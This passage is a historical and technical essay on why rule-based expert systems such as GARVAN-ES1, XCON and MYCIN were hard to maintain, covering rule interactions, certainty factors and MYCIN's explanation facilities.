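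Maintenance probably played a part because it was hard to fund. Miller notes that agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health fund new ideas but stop funding a project once it has become "ongoing development". A mature system then needs support from its home institution, fees from users or a commercial buyer. Van Ginneken thought that research groups rarely had the resources for long-term upkeep and that professional organisations should take it on. QMR depended on sales, so when customers lost interest, it risked losing the main source of money for revising its profiles. QMR's history fits abandonment, one of the four meanings of "collapse", and the evidence that changes became unsafe or slow is weak.

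### GARVAN-ES1's thyroid rules

GARVAN-ES1 had a much narrower task. It added a short comment to a patient's thyroid hormone results from the laboratory to help the patient's doctor interpret them. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) cites a 1986 survey that listed GARVAN-ES1 among the first four medical expert systems in routine use. Its maintainers worked on it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

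Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, reports that work on an expert system for thyroid tests never came to a natural end, even though the subject seemed ideal. The inputs were a few measurements and a line or two from the doctor who ordered the test, and the laboratory equipment did not change during the project. Yet the maintainers always found another significant addition or major conceptual error. Rules that had started as simple, separate pieces of knowledge became complicated and confusing, and Menzies reproduces one that had been through three years of maintenance.

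*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule file that is probably GARVAN-ES1's rule base or closely related to it, shows what such rules looked like near the end of this period. The file is dated "9/11/89", which could mean September or November 1989. It survives with a public collection of thyroid data that, according to the data-sharing site OpenML, includes 9,172 patient records from the Garvan Institute.

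One of its rules detects patients whose dose of thyroxine, the main thyroid hormone, is too high. Thyroxine is also known as T4. T3 is a second thyroid hormone, and TSH is the signal from the pituitary gland that tells the thyroid to produce more. In plain words, the rule prints "Elevated thyroid hormones consistent with over-replacement" if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one of the following is true:
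  - (a) the patient takes thyroxine, is not a screening case, and has high thyroxine, normal T3 and a low or missing TSH;
  - (b) the patient takes thyroxine and has high thyroxine, high T3 and low TSH;
  - (c) the patient takes thyroxine and has thyroxine and T3 that are both high or borderline high.
- One of two measures of the thyroxine available to the body is clearly high, not just borderline.
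- Total thyroxine is clearly high, not just borderline.
- TSH is low or undetectable.

The original rule contains 19 tests. It checks three times whether the patient takes thyroxine, when once would do. Alternative (b) is also redundant, since any patient who meets it also meets (c). Maintainers probably built up the rule over time, adding alternatives as new cases came up and leaving the old ones alone, because when nobody is sure why a condition is there, removing it is riskier than adding another.

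Other parts of the file also look as if they were patched over years. To find out whether a patient takes thyroxine, the program searches the doctor's note for a list of words that includes the misspellings "throxin" and "thryoxin". Another rule checks for Graves' disease by searching for "graves", "guaves" and "gaves". One rule appears twice, and the copies differ only in a code number. At least five rules are marked "possibly wrong see ken". Ken evidently knew something that the file did not contain, so a later maintainer who couldn't ask him would have had little to go on.

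The file also casts some doubt on the idea that GARVAN-ES1 worked in a static domain. The equipment may have stayed the same, but several rules depend on which hospital or clinic sent the sample. Patients from certain sources count as "sick" or "pregnant" by default. If a clinic began seeing different kinds of patients, those rules would need to change too.

### More rules for rarer cases

Growth alone doesn't show that maintenance was going badly. The easy cases come first, and each further gain in accuracy may need more rules than the last. GARVAN-ES1's task was like this. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, used a set of Garvan cases in which 77.3 per cent needed no comment, so a program that never commented would have been right on all of those. The thyroid rules handled the rest, which they divided into dozens of categories,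 many presumably rare.

Menzies cites an experiment in which Jason Catlett measured a similar trade-off. For eleven classification problems, Catlett used a program called C4.5 to learn decision trees, which are branching series of tests, from examples. He compared trees learned from all the examples with trees learned from a random half. On average, the trees learned from all the examples had an error rate 0.97 percentage points lower and were 53 per cent larger. If hand-written rules behave the same way, maintainers can expect a rule base to keep growing long after users stop noticing any improvement.

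It is unclear whether GARVAN-ES1's growth was slowing. Menzies found that a straight line and a flattening curve fitted its size over time about equally well, and the program went out of service before there was enough data to tell which was right. A flattening curve would mean that the experts were approaching a complete set of rules, though even on that curve they were still years from finishing.

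### Why experts' rules didn't stay correct

Paul Compton, who worked on GARVAN-ES1, came to think that the cause lay in how experts explain their decisions. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argue that experts always give a justification for a decision rather than a report of how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems start when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule and the program applies it elsewhere.

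Richards illustrates this with a toy example. An expert shown a frog and a leopard might say that the first is a frog because it croaks. That is a good reason, since leopards don't croak, but a program with the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog" will get the first toad wrong. The expert can easily correct it by pointing out that the toad has shorter back legs. He didn't mention legs before because they weren't relevant to telling a frog from a leopard, and he could hardly have listed in advance every animal that might be confused with a frog.

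The thyroid rules have a medical equivalent. Suppose that a patient's thyroxine and T3 are both low but TSH has not risen. The file contains different comments for the same results, depending on what else the laboratory knows:

| What the laboratory knows | Comment on the report |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Probably an effect of some other illness; a pituitary problem is possible but unlikely |
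| The patient is ill | An effect of the illness |
| The patient has had thyroid surgery | Consistent with surgery |
| The patient takes thyroxine | The dose is too low |
| The patient takes a drug against an overactive thyroid | Consistent with the drug |

If an expert saw only the second patient, "low hormones without a rise in TSH" would be a good reason to blame the illness. The fourth patient shows that this reason is incomplete, so the knowledge engineer has to add "unless the patient takes thyroxine". A rule that began with two conditions can end up with many such exceptions.

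The claim that experts *never* report how they reach a decision is stronger than the evidence for it. Compton and Jansen based it on maintaining one system, and they write only that the system's problems "suggest" this explanation. The growth of the rule base can't confirm it either, because Catlett's decision trees also kept growing, and C4.5 built those without any justifications from experts. A large number of rare cases would be enough to explain the growth in both.

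A study by Mildred Shaw, which Menzies also cites, supports this more directly. Shaw had geologists build models of the same subject and then review their own and each other's twelve weeks later. One geologist understood about three-fifths of her own earlier model. She understood 31.2 per cent of a colleague's model and agreed with 8.3 per cent of it. The geologists' written models must have left out much of what they relied on, since they had not become less competent in three months.

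The seven physicians' agreement about perinephric abscess is striking compared with the results from Shaw's geologists. The physicians worked from the same articles and used the same vocabulary and editing program. They also had an easier question to answer. An Internist-1 profile records the findings observed in patients with a disease, and a physician can look these up without knowing how she herself makes a diagnosis. GARVAN-ES1's rules had to reproduce an expert's judgement about what to tell a doctor in a given situation. This difference probably explains more about the two systems' maintenance than their size does, since Internist-1 was by far the larger.

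Compton and Jansen proposed storing each piece of knowledge with the case that had prompted it. This idea led to ripple-down rules, in which each correction is an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer. Their method also used more frequent regression tests than QMR's. Maintainers kept every case that had forced a change and rechecked them all after each new change.

Compton's group used this approach in PEIRS, a larger successor to GARVAN-ES1 that commented on a wider range of laboratory tests. PEIRS went into use with about 200 rules and had grown to about 1,800 by the time Kang and colleagues wrote. According to Menzies, the people who paid for PEIRS never expected it to be finished. They made maintenance a permanent item in their budget and planned for an expert to review its diagnoses and change some of its knowledge every day.

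## Why could a change to one rule have unforeseen effects?

The budget for PEIRS paid for an expert to change some of the system's knowledge every day. Such changes are safe only if the maintainer can tell what else they will affect, which was hard in a rule base like XCON's. The reasons are easiest to see in OPS5, the language XCON was written in.

### Rules that share facts

A programmer who changes a procedure in a conventional program can search the code for calls to it. OPS5 rules affect each other only through the facts in working memory, so there are no calls to find.

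*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) examines the problem in an OPS5 program that turned astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters the telescope's schedulers needed. The program went into operation in December 1985, and eight months later its main developer handed the rules over to a colleague who had had little to do with the project.

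The rules were split into files by goal. Someone adding a rule about merging two exposures could find similar rules to copy, but the files didn't show what the new rule would affect later in the run. For example, one rule for merging exposures changed a pair's label from "mergeable" to "unmerged", and a rule for a different goal, merging alignments, looked for pairs labelled "unmerged". Editing the first rule could therefore change how the program merged alignments, even though that rule didn't mention alignments.

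Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing a link between two rules wherever a fact that one of them writes could match a condition of the other. A maintainer could then look up which rules an addition might directly affect:

- A new rule that creates a fact may affect every rule with a condition that the fact could match.
- A new rule that deletes a fact may affect the other rules that use it, because it may delete the fact before they fire. The rules that create the fact carry on as before.
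- A new rule that modifies a fact may do both, since OPS5 treats a modification as a deletion followed by a creation.

They had not yet built a tool to draw these links. The method also shows only possible effects, because the actual effects in a given run depend on the data and conflict resolution.

### A new rule that fires first

When several rules match, OPS5 prefers those that use the newest facts. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) explains that OPS5 breaks a tie by taking the rule with the most tests in its conditions, and chooses arbitrarily if rules are still tied. Forgy argued that these preferences made it easy to add a rule and have it fire at the right time. McDermott wrote that R1 relied "heavily" on the preference for special cases. The same preference can make a new rule displace an old one that was working well.

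In this invented example, a cabinet has one top space and one bottom space, and removable disks must go on top so that people can reach them. A real XCON rule also puts a removable disk in the top space of a cabinet.

- Rule 1: If the step is "place fixed disks", and a fixed disk is waiting, and the bottom space is free, then put the disk in the bottom space.
- Rule 2: If the step is "place fixed disks", then end that step and start "place removable disks".
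- Rule 3: If the step is "place removable disks", and a removable disk is waiting, and the top space is free, then put the disk in the top space.

The company now starts selling a fixed disk, the model X, that overheats in the bottom space. A maintainer adds a rule for it:

- Rule 4: If the step is "place fixed disks", and a fixed disk is waiting, and it is a model X, and the top space is free, then put the disk in the top space.

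A customer orders a model X and a removable disk. The table shows working memory after each cycle, without and with the new rule.

| Cycle | Rules 1 to 3 only | With Rule 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Step: fixed disks. Top: free. Bottom: free. Waiting: model X, removable disk | The same |
| 1 | Rules 1 and 2 match; Rule 1 fires. Step: fixed disks. Top: free. Bottom: model X. Waiting: removable disk | Rules 1, 2 and 4 match; Rule 4 fires. Step: fixed disks. Top: model X. Bottom: free. Waiting: removable disk |
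| 2 | Rule 2 fires. Step: removable disks. Top: free. Bottom: model X. Waiting: removable disk | Rule 2 fires. Step: removable disks. Top: model X. Bottom: free. Waiting: removable disk |
| 3 | Rule 3 fires. Step: removable disks. Top: removable disk. Bottom: model X. Waiting: nothing | No rule matches, and the program stops. The removable disk is still waiting |

In the first cycle, Rules 1 and 4 match the same facts, so neither has newer ones, and the system picks Rule 4 because it has one more test. Rule 4 then takes the only space that the removable disk could use in the next step.

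Rule 4 is correct about the model X, and Rule 3 is unchanged. If the maintainer tested Rule 4 on an order for a model X alone, it would work. Regression tests would also miss the fault, because the stored orders date from before the company sold the model X. The fault appears only when a customer orders both kinds of disk.

OPS5 measures specificity by counting a rule's tests, which adds to the risk. Rule 4 isn't really a special case of Rule 1, since one checks for a free top space and the other for a free bottom space, but OPS5 compares only the number of tests. A condition added to make a rule safer can therefore also move it ahead of competing rules.

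### Missing exceptions

The obvious repair is to make Rule 4 also require that no removable disk is waiting. With the same order, Rule 4 then no longer matches at the start, so Rule 1 puts the model X in the bottom space and Rule 3 puts the removable disk on top. The diagram looks complete because every disk has a place, but the model X will overheat.

Rule 1 lacked an exception for the model X, but nobody could notice this while Rule 4 always fired first. To get the order right, the maintainer must also exclude the model X from Rule 1 and write a rule that adds a second cabinet. One new product has required two new rules and a change to an old one.

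Real rule bases are also missing many exceptions. McDermott found that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. He had written two subtasks as ordinary code because the experts swore they had told him everything relevant. They had not, and the 1980 rewrite replaced that code with about 25 rules.

### Instructions disguised as facts

The condition that repaired Rule 4, "no removable disk is waiting", is really an instruction about order: deal with removable disks first. This is control knowledge, and XCON's rules contained a good deal of it. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of lecture notes, includes an English translation of a real XCON rule, with comments on each condition. The rule puts a removable disk drive called an RL02 in a disk cabinet. At least five of its fourteen conditions concern when to act:

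| Condition | Reason given in the comments |
|---|---|
| No disk on the IDC bus, one of the computer's data channels, is still waiting | XCON must place all those disks first |
| No other waiting RL02 has a controller closer to the processor | Disks with closer controllers go first, in case space runs out |
| No cabinet of another type has an unused disk space | XCON must fill those spaces first |
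| Nothing is connected to the disk yet | The rule has not yet done its work |
| No disk is connected to the controller yet | The rule has not yet done its work |

Without the comments, a maintainer could easily mistake the condition about the IDC bus for a technical restriction on RL02 drives. The condition also makes the rule depend on every rule that places IDC disks. If DEC introduced a new IDC disk and nobody wrote a rule for placing it, the disk would stay unplaced. This rule could then never fire for an order that included the new disk and an RL02, so the RL02 would stay unplaced too. A maintainer looking for the fault among the RL02 rules would find nothing wrong with them.

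Sometimes the order in which rules must fire is not written down. In the demonstration version of R1, for example, the rules for checking whether a subtask was finished had to fire last, but no condition recorded this. Each was so general that it fired only after every other applicable rule in its subtask. Grouping the rules by subtask also let McDermott leave out conditions that were always true at that stage. This kept the rules short, but a maintainer who reused one elsewhere would have had to know which conditions McDermott had left out.

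Davis and King warned about such practices in 1977. They cited Thomas Moran, whose program's rules used special markers in working memory to signal to each other. Moran complained that "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track". They also gave an example from MYCIN, a type of rule roughly of the form "if A seems true, and B seems true, then that is more evidence for A". The test for A, though it looks circular, is there to stop the program from asking the physician about B, a rare condition, when there is no reason to suspect A. William Clancey later studied the control knowledge in MYCIN's rules in detail.

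R1's developers at first thought that their rules had avoided the problem. In 1981 McDermott and Steele wrote in *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints* that there were "no necessary interdependencies among R1's rules", since each rule specified exactly when it could safely apply. The paper describes how they added the 87 rules for customers' special requirements. When a requirement became relevant, these rules took control from the ordinary ones, made the change and returned control.

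McDermott and Steele had to add conditions to about 20 of the 673 existing rules so that the new rules could fire first. That is only 3 per cent, which supports McDermott's claim that R1 absorbed the new ability with virtually no change. But the added conditions held the old rules back for the new ones, so the rules had become interdependent. The developers still knew why each condition was there, whereas DEC's later maintainers had to work this out for thousands of rules.

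### Rules with certainty factors

XCON's rules were all-or-nothing, whereas MYCIN attached a certainty factor to a rule, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Rules with certainty factors can interfere with each other even if the order in which they fire makes no difference.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013; originally from 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "modular". Rules are syntactically modular if an author can add or delete one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if the others also remain valid after the change. Davis and King's argument about adding rules establishes only syntactic modularity.

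A rule with a certainty factor remains valid only if its number is still right. Heckerman and Horvitz write this requirement as

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅),

where CF is the certainty factor, H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence in the rule and e is any other evidence. In words, E must change belief in H by the same amount whether or not e is already known. They show that this holds only under conditional independence. Once it is settled whether H is true, learning e must not make E any more or less likely, and this has to hold both if H is true and if it is false.

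Heckerman and Horvitz use urns as examples. Suppose someone holds one of two urns, each containing three balls. Two of the balls in urn A are black, but only one in urn B is. The person draws balls one at a time and puts each back, so drawing a black ball is always twice as likely from urn A as from urn B. They convert this likelihood ratio, λ, into a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, so the rule "if the ball is black, it is urn A" has a factor of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The rule is modular because earlier draws don't change this factor.

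Now suppose that there are three equally likely urns. Urn 1 has equal numbers of black and white balls, urn 2 has only white balls, and urn 3 has only black ones. The right factor for "if the ball is black, it is urn 1" depends on what came before:

- If the black ball is the first draw, it has a probability of 1/2 from urn 1 and also 1/2 from the other two urns taken together. So λ is 1 and the factor is 0. The probability of urn 1 stays at 1/3.
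- If a white ball came first, urn 3 is impossible. A black ball then rules out urn 2 as well, so the probability of urn 1 jumps from 1/3 to 1, and the factor should be 1.

No single number is right in both cases, because "not urn 1" covers two possibilities whose relative probabilities shift as evidence comes in. The same problem arises whenever there are more than two competing hypotheses and several pieces of evidence, as is usual in medical diagnosis.

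Rules can also interfere with each other when one piece of evidence has two possible causes. In a story that Heckerman and Horvitz borrow from Kim and Pearl, Mr Holmes learns from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing. He suspects a burglary until he hears on the radio about an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. If a knowledge engineer adds rules about earthquakes, the factor on the old rule "if the alarm rings, there is a burglary" becomes too high for cases like this one, even though nobody has changed that rule.

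Internist-1 made the same assumption, according to a companion paper, *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014). The points it gave a finding didn't depend on the patient's other findings, so two findings that nearly always occur together would both count in full. Physicians nevertheless kept its profiles in good order for decades. The argument proves that such numbers can't be exactly right in most real subjects, but it doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses resulted or that maintenance became impractical.

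Heckerman and Horvitz accept that rules without uncertainty are semantically modular, unless a new rule contradicts an old one. For example, no addition to a knowledge base can falsify the rule that parallel lines don't intersect. XCON's rules also had no uncertainty, but they weren't modular in this sense because they changed facts as well as deducing them. "The top space is free" stops being true when a rule fills the space, which is how Rule 4 caused problems.

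Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams as an alternative to certainty factors. In these diagrams, arrows show which things directly affect which others. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day, and that he played a trick on the neighbour last year, he adds one arrow to "phone call" and re-estimates only the probabilities for that call. The interactions must still be recorded, which can take a lot of work. An alarm with two possible causes needs probabilities for four combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024, though Kim and Pearl found a way to reduce this work in many situations. But a maintainer can see from the arrows which probabilities to reconsider.

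### How many interactions could there be?

XCON's maintainers had no such diagram. Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules, which makes 6,200 × 6,199 ÷ 2, or about 19.2 million, pairs of rules. The number of pairs that could interact was probably far smaller, since many rules had few facts in common. But counting pairs leaves out effects that need three or more rules.

The number of pairs of rules grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. The 750 or so rules that DEC tested in 1979 make about 281,000 pairs. By 1987 there were about eight times as many rules and 68 times as many pairs. According to the University of Auckland notes, XCON had 10,129 rules by September 1988, which would make about 51 million pairs. An increase that large in about a year may partly reflect the rewrite or a different way of counting.

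Dividing the rules into isolated groups would reduce the number of pairs that could interact. Suppose DEC had split the 6,200 rules into 100 subtasks of 62 rules each, and that rules in different subtasks could not affect one another. Each subtask would have 62 × 61 ÷ 2 = 1,891 pairs, for a total of 189,100, about 1 per cent of the original number. XCON's rules did belong to subtasks, but rules in different subtasks could still affect one another. In the disk example, Rules 3 and 4 belong to different steps but conflict because both steps use the same cabinet.

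With half of XCON's rules changing each year, DEC's maintainers handled about 12 changed rules every working day. Comparing each changed rule with all the others would have taken about 74,000 comparisons a day, or about 730 in the imaginary split system. No one would make all those comparisons, so maintainers had to judge which few rules might matter, and control knowledge hidden in the rules' conditions made this judgment harder.

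Lindenmayer and colleagues suggested a better measure than the total number of pairs. They would divide the number of actual links between rules by the square of the number of rules, so a result of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. They gave no figure for the Hubble program, and without one for XCON we cannot tell how close XCON came to the upper bound.

### Was the subject matter to blame?

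Some of these difficulties would arise in any program. For example, a cabinet has only one top space, so if two disks need it, someone has to decide which one gets it. DEC's earlier conventional programs had failed, and McDermott doubted that traditional tools could have produced a program like R1 nearly as quickly. The rule format may therefore have made XCON possible as well as hard to maintain.

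Events outside the program also affected how often its knowledge needed updating. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) describes a similar problem with expert systems for law. Legislators amend and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable intervals, and Bench-Capon and Coenen thought the resulting maintenance problems had limited the use of such systems. When a law is amended, the stored knowledge about it becomes out of date, whether that knowledge is in rules or in tables.

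Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, put more of the blame on the rules. They called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and argued that large rule bases are hard to change because it is usually unclear what job each rule does. They also thought implicit conflict resolution made rules harder to predict. They were presenting their own language to address both problems, so they had a reason to favor this diagnosis, but the disk example and the RL02 rule illustrate the faults they describe.

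R1's rewrite in 1980 is stronger evidence that the way people wrote the rules mattered. McDermott's group cut the number of rules by about a third while the job of configuring a VAX stayed essentially the same, so the job did not require all of the original rules. The new version was also made of rules, so much of the fault lay in how the program had grown piece by piece, not in the use of rules as such.

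GARVAN-ES1 is also evidence that the rate of change doesn't explain everything, because its subject was fairly stable. But its many rare cases made the task complex, so the subject may still have been a cause.

Davis and King's paper suggests that what matters is how well the rule format suits the task. They thought rules worked well for subjects with many separate situations that call for independent actions, and badly for processes whose parts need close coordination. Configuration had features of both. McDermott described it as a series of "loosely coupled" subtasks in a set order, but the subtasks all drew on the same limited space. Davis and King considered it a warning sign if rule writers often needed special markers to make one particular rule fire after another. XCON's conditions about order are milder than such markers, but they also coordinate actions that the rule format treats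 as independent.

DEC's products therefore determined how many real interactions there were and how often they changed, while the way DEC wrote its rules determined how easily a maintainer could find those interactions. The high rate of change explains why XCON took a lot of work to maintain from the start, but not why changes became harder over the years. The growing range of computers probably accounts for part of that. The best way to separate the causes would be to keep the same products and change only how the program represented them. DEC began something close to that experiment when it decided to rewrite XCON in RIME.

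## Did the systems' explanations let people check them?

A maintainer who found an odd condition in one of XCON's rules had to work out why it was there. MYCIN's builders tried to spare people some of this work by having the program explain its reasoning. Before recommending drugs for an infection, MYCIN asked the physician a series of questions. Instead of answering a question, the physician could type WHY to see the question's purpose, or HOW to see the basis for an earlier conclusion.

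The WHY command began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp. The team realised that an English version would also show physicians why the program was asking a question, and Randall Davis developed the command into WHY and HOW.

### A short trace

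Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which MYCIN has just asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician uses each command twice:

| Command | What MYCIN displayed, in brief |
|---|---|
| WHY | The answer helps determine the organism's category. The organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. (Rule 37) |
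| WHY, a second time | The category helps determine the organism's identity. (Rule 3) |
| HOW, about oxygen | Rule 27 gave strong evidence (0.8) that the organism grows with or without oxygen, and weak evidence (0.2) that it grows only without it. |
| HOW, about the staining test | The physician had supplied this result in answer to question 11. |

Each WHY takes the user one step up from a question towards the program's main goal, and each HOW takes the user down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it.

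MYCIN could explain its conclusions because it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including which condition had made a rule fail. After a consultation, a physician could ask why the program had ruled out streptococcus. In one case, only Rule 33 could have suggested streptococcus, and it failed because it required a round organism and this one was rod-shaped.

MYCIN produced its explanations by translating its rules into English, so nobody had to write the explanations separately. The team built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, which let the program translate a new rule as soon as someone added it. The physician saw the rule that the program had actually used, whereas we can't assume that a language model's account of its own reasoning describes how it reached its answer.

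Explanations could also expose a misunderstanding before it did any harm. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician could type WHY repeatedly and see that answering "no" would make the program conclude, with certainty, that the patient had not received steroids. It would then disregard a rule linking steroids to three kinds of bacteria. A physician who knew the patient was taking steroids could have seen that "no" was wrong.

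### What GUIDON could not teach

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and set out to use its rules to teach medical students. His program, GUIDON, was working by early 1979. It had about 200 teaching rules, which determined, for example, when to offer a hint or ask for a diagnosis. It judged a student's answer by comparing the organisms the student named with those MYCIN's rules supported.

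GUIDON's teaching rules were kept separate from the medical ones, which made it easy to adapt to other subjects. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986), Clancey reports that adapting it to teach from a knowledge base about structural engineering took about an hour. But GUIDON sometimes rejected good answers. One student suggested that a 34-year-old patient's infection might be due to *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this organism, although MYCIN had a rule linking the organism to patients aged 15 to 55.

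That rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet checked, so MYCIN had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON treated the student's reasoning as wrong. The rule didn't distinguish age, which was the evidence, from other conditions that only controlled when the rule applied. In a different rule, about alcoholism, a condition on age had nothing to do with the cause of the infection.

In *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) called it "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could help a student. It had been designed for physicians, who could supply much of the medical knowledge its explanations left out.

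### One rule, condition by condition

The alcoholism rule shows what was missing. If all five of its conditions hold, MYCIN concludes that there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3), now called pneumococcus, or *E. coli* (0.2). The conditions look alike, but Clancey found that they did different jobs:

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis | Makes MYCIN settle this before going further |
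| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | Limits the rule to cases without direct laboratory evidence of the organism |
| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Makes MYCIN settle the type of meningitis before looking for particular bacteria |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | Prevents a question about whether a child is an alcoholic |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the evidence for the two organisms |

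The rule leaves out the medical reason for its conclusion. Alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which can carry organisms into the lungs, and are less able to resist infection. A reader must also know that pneumococcus commonly lives in the throat and can travel from the lungs through the blood to the membranes around the brain.

The rule also leaves out why its conditions are in that order. Logically, five conditions joined by "and" mean the same in any order, but MYCIN checked them from first to last. If a maintainer swapped conditions 4 and 5, the program could ask whether a four-year-old was an alcoholic. The rule would still produce the same conclusions from the same facts, so testing only the diagnosis would not reveal the change.

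The order of the rules usually had no such purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, which was relevant to pneumococcus, then asked three questions relevant to a different bacterium, then returned to pneumococcus by asking whether the patient's spleen had been removed. Someone trying to understand the program would have to learn that the order of conditions mattered, but that the order of questions could depend only on when the team wrote the rules.

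A much shorter rule had puzzled Clancey since his first months on the project. The rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that he had understood every word but not why the rule was correct. It is correct because tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A physician who knows this can break the rule if the infection might kill the child and no other drug is available. Clancey's accounts give the age limit as seven in some places and eight in others, and a maintainer can't tell from the rule alone which is right. A maintainer who knows the medical reason would at least know to look up when the permanent teeth finish forming.

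### Reading the parts and understanding the whole

Clancey could read all of MYCIN's roughly 400 rules, but he had to diagram how their goals depended on each other to see the program's overall plan. MYCIN first established whether there was an infection, then its general type, then which cultures could be trusted, and then which organisms were present. For meningitis without direct laboratory evidence, it then decided whether the cause was bacterial and which bacteria the treatment should cover. This plan was implicit in the order of conditions across many rules and was not written in any single rule.

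The meaning of a term could also drift from rule to rule. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because different rules needed it for different purposes. Each rule still worked, so the drift could go unnoticed. Clancey at first hoped that a better-organised knowledge base would prevent such drift, but by 1993 he considered drift an inherent part of revising concepts.

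Someone can read every rule in an expert system and still not understand the whole. This is partly because rules affect each other, and software can help with that by listing the facts they share. But rules can also omit the reasons behind them, and no analysis of the rules can recover those. MYCIN's rules, for example, did not include the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

### Which kinds of oversight did the traces support?

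MYCIN's traces helped most with one of the four abilities that make up oversight, finding the cause of an error. A physician or engineer who doubted a conclusion could trace it back to a rule or to an answer someone had typed in. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that medical experts and knowledge engineers found the explanations valuable for debugging. Gorry, an MIT researcher whose 1973 essay influenced the MYCIN team, had argued for explanations partly so that experts could find and correct a faulty step.

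The explanations were less help in *detecting* an error. A physician might spot a false fact or a dubious rule, but a trace couldn't show important evidence that no rule mentioned. Bobrow and colleagues noted that systems like MYCIN often failed to state the limits of their knowledge. Clancey gives the example of a fungal meningitis that appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A specialist could work this out from how the disease spreads, while MYCIN had only its rules. By 1993 Clancey thought a better exercise for students would have been to find new cases that MYCIN got wrong and explain why.

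MYCIN could help people predict the effects of a change by listing, for each type of fact, the rules that used it and the rules that could establish it. The Hubble team was still only proposing similar links in 1987. MYCIN's lists did not show how a change would affect the final diagnosis.

The traces helped least with correcting rules safely, because a maintainer who found the faulty rule still could not see why it had been written that way. One rule contained a table of certainty factors for several kinds of infection across five ranges of protein level in spinal fluid. An expert could summarise the table's main idea in one sentence by saying that low protein suggests a viral infection and high protein suggests a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis. Clancey thought a physician new to MYCIN would need such an explanation before changing the table.

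Clancey's 1981 report says that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them hard to modify. It is not clear how many people tried or how often their changes caused errors, and Clancey was developing a successor that he expected to be easier to understand. But when he reorganised the rules, he needed many hours with the people who wrote them to untangle them, even though he had worked on MYCIN for years. That is fairly strong evidence that the rules and traces alone were not enough to understand the system.

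MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so this evidence concerns how well people could understand a rule base, not a failure to maintain one in service. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter in the book, gives the reasons it wasn't used. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and physicians would have had to retype laboratory results that were already on other computers. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, and funding was hard to get for expanding the knowledge base of a program that already worked well. The team stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice badly out of date.

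The team intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, so nobody found out whether its explanations would help physicians catch bad advice in practice. In a survey, 200 physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program, but this doesn't show that they could use explanations to find mistakes.

### Separating strategy from medicine

NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical knowledge. Clancey and Reed Letsinger based the strategy partly on recordings of Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician who was good at explaining how to approach a diagnosis. For example, Beckett would tell students to ask general questions before narrowing down, or to consider serious causes as well as common ones.

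NEOMYCIN expressed this strategy in 75 "metarules", which determined what the program investigated next and contained no medical terms. One metarule was to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the unusual causes in its medical knowledge and investigated each in turn. A low white blood cell count was relevant to some of them, but the program first asked more broadly whether the patient's defences were weakened, as a physician would.

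Separating the diagnostic strategy from the medical knowledge let people see NEOMYCIN's plan. Its version of the WHY command could explain that the program was testing a hypothesis or trying to distinguish between several, instead of just displaying a medical rule. The separation should also have made some changes easier. A maintainer could add an unusual cause of meningitis to the medical knowledge without repeating instructions about when to consider it, or revise the strategy without editing every medical rule it affected.

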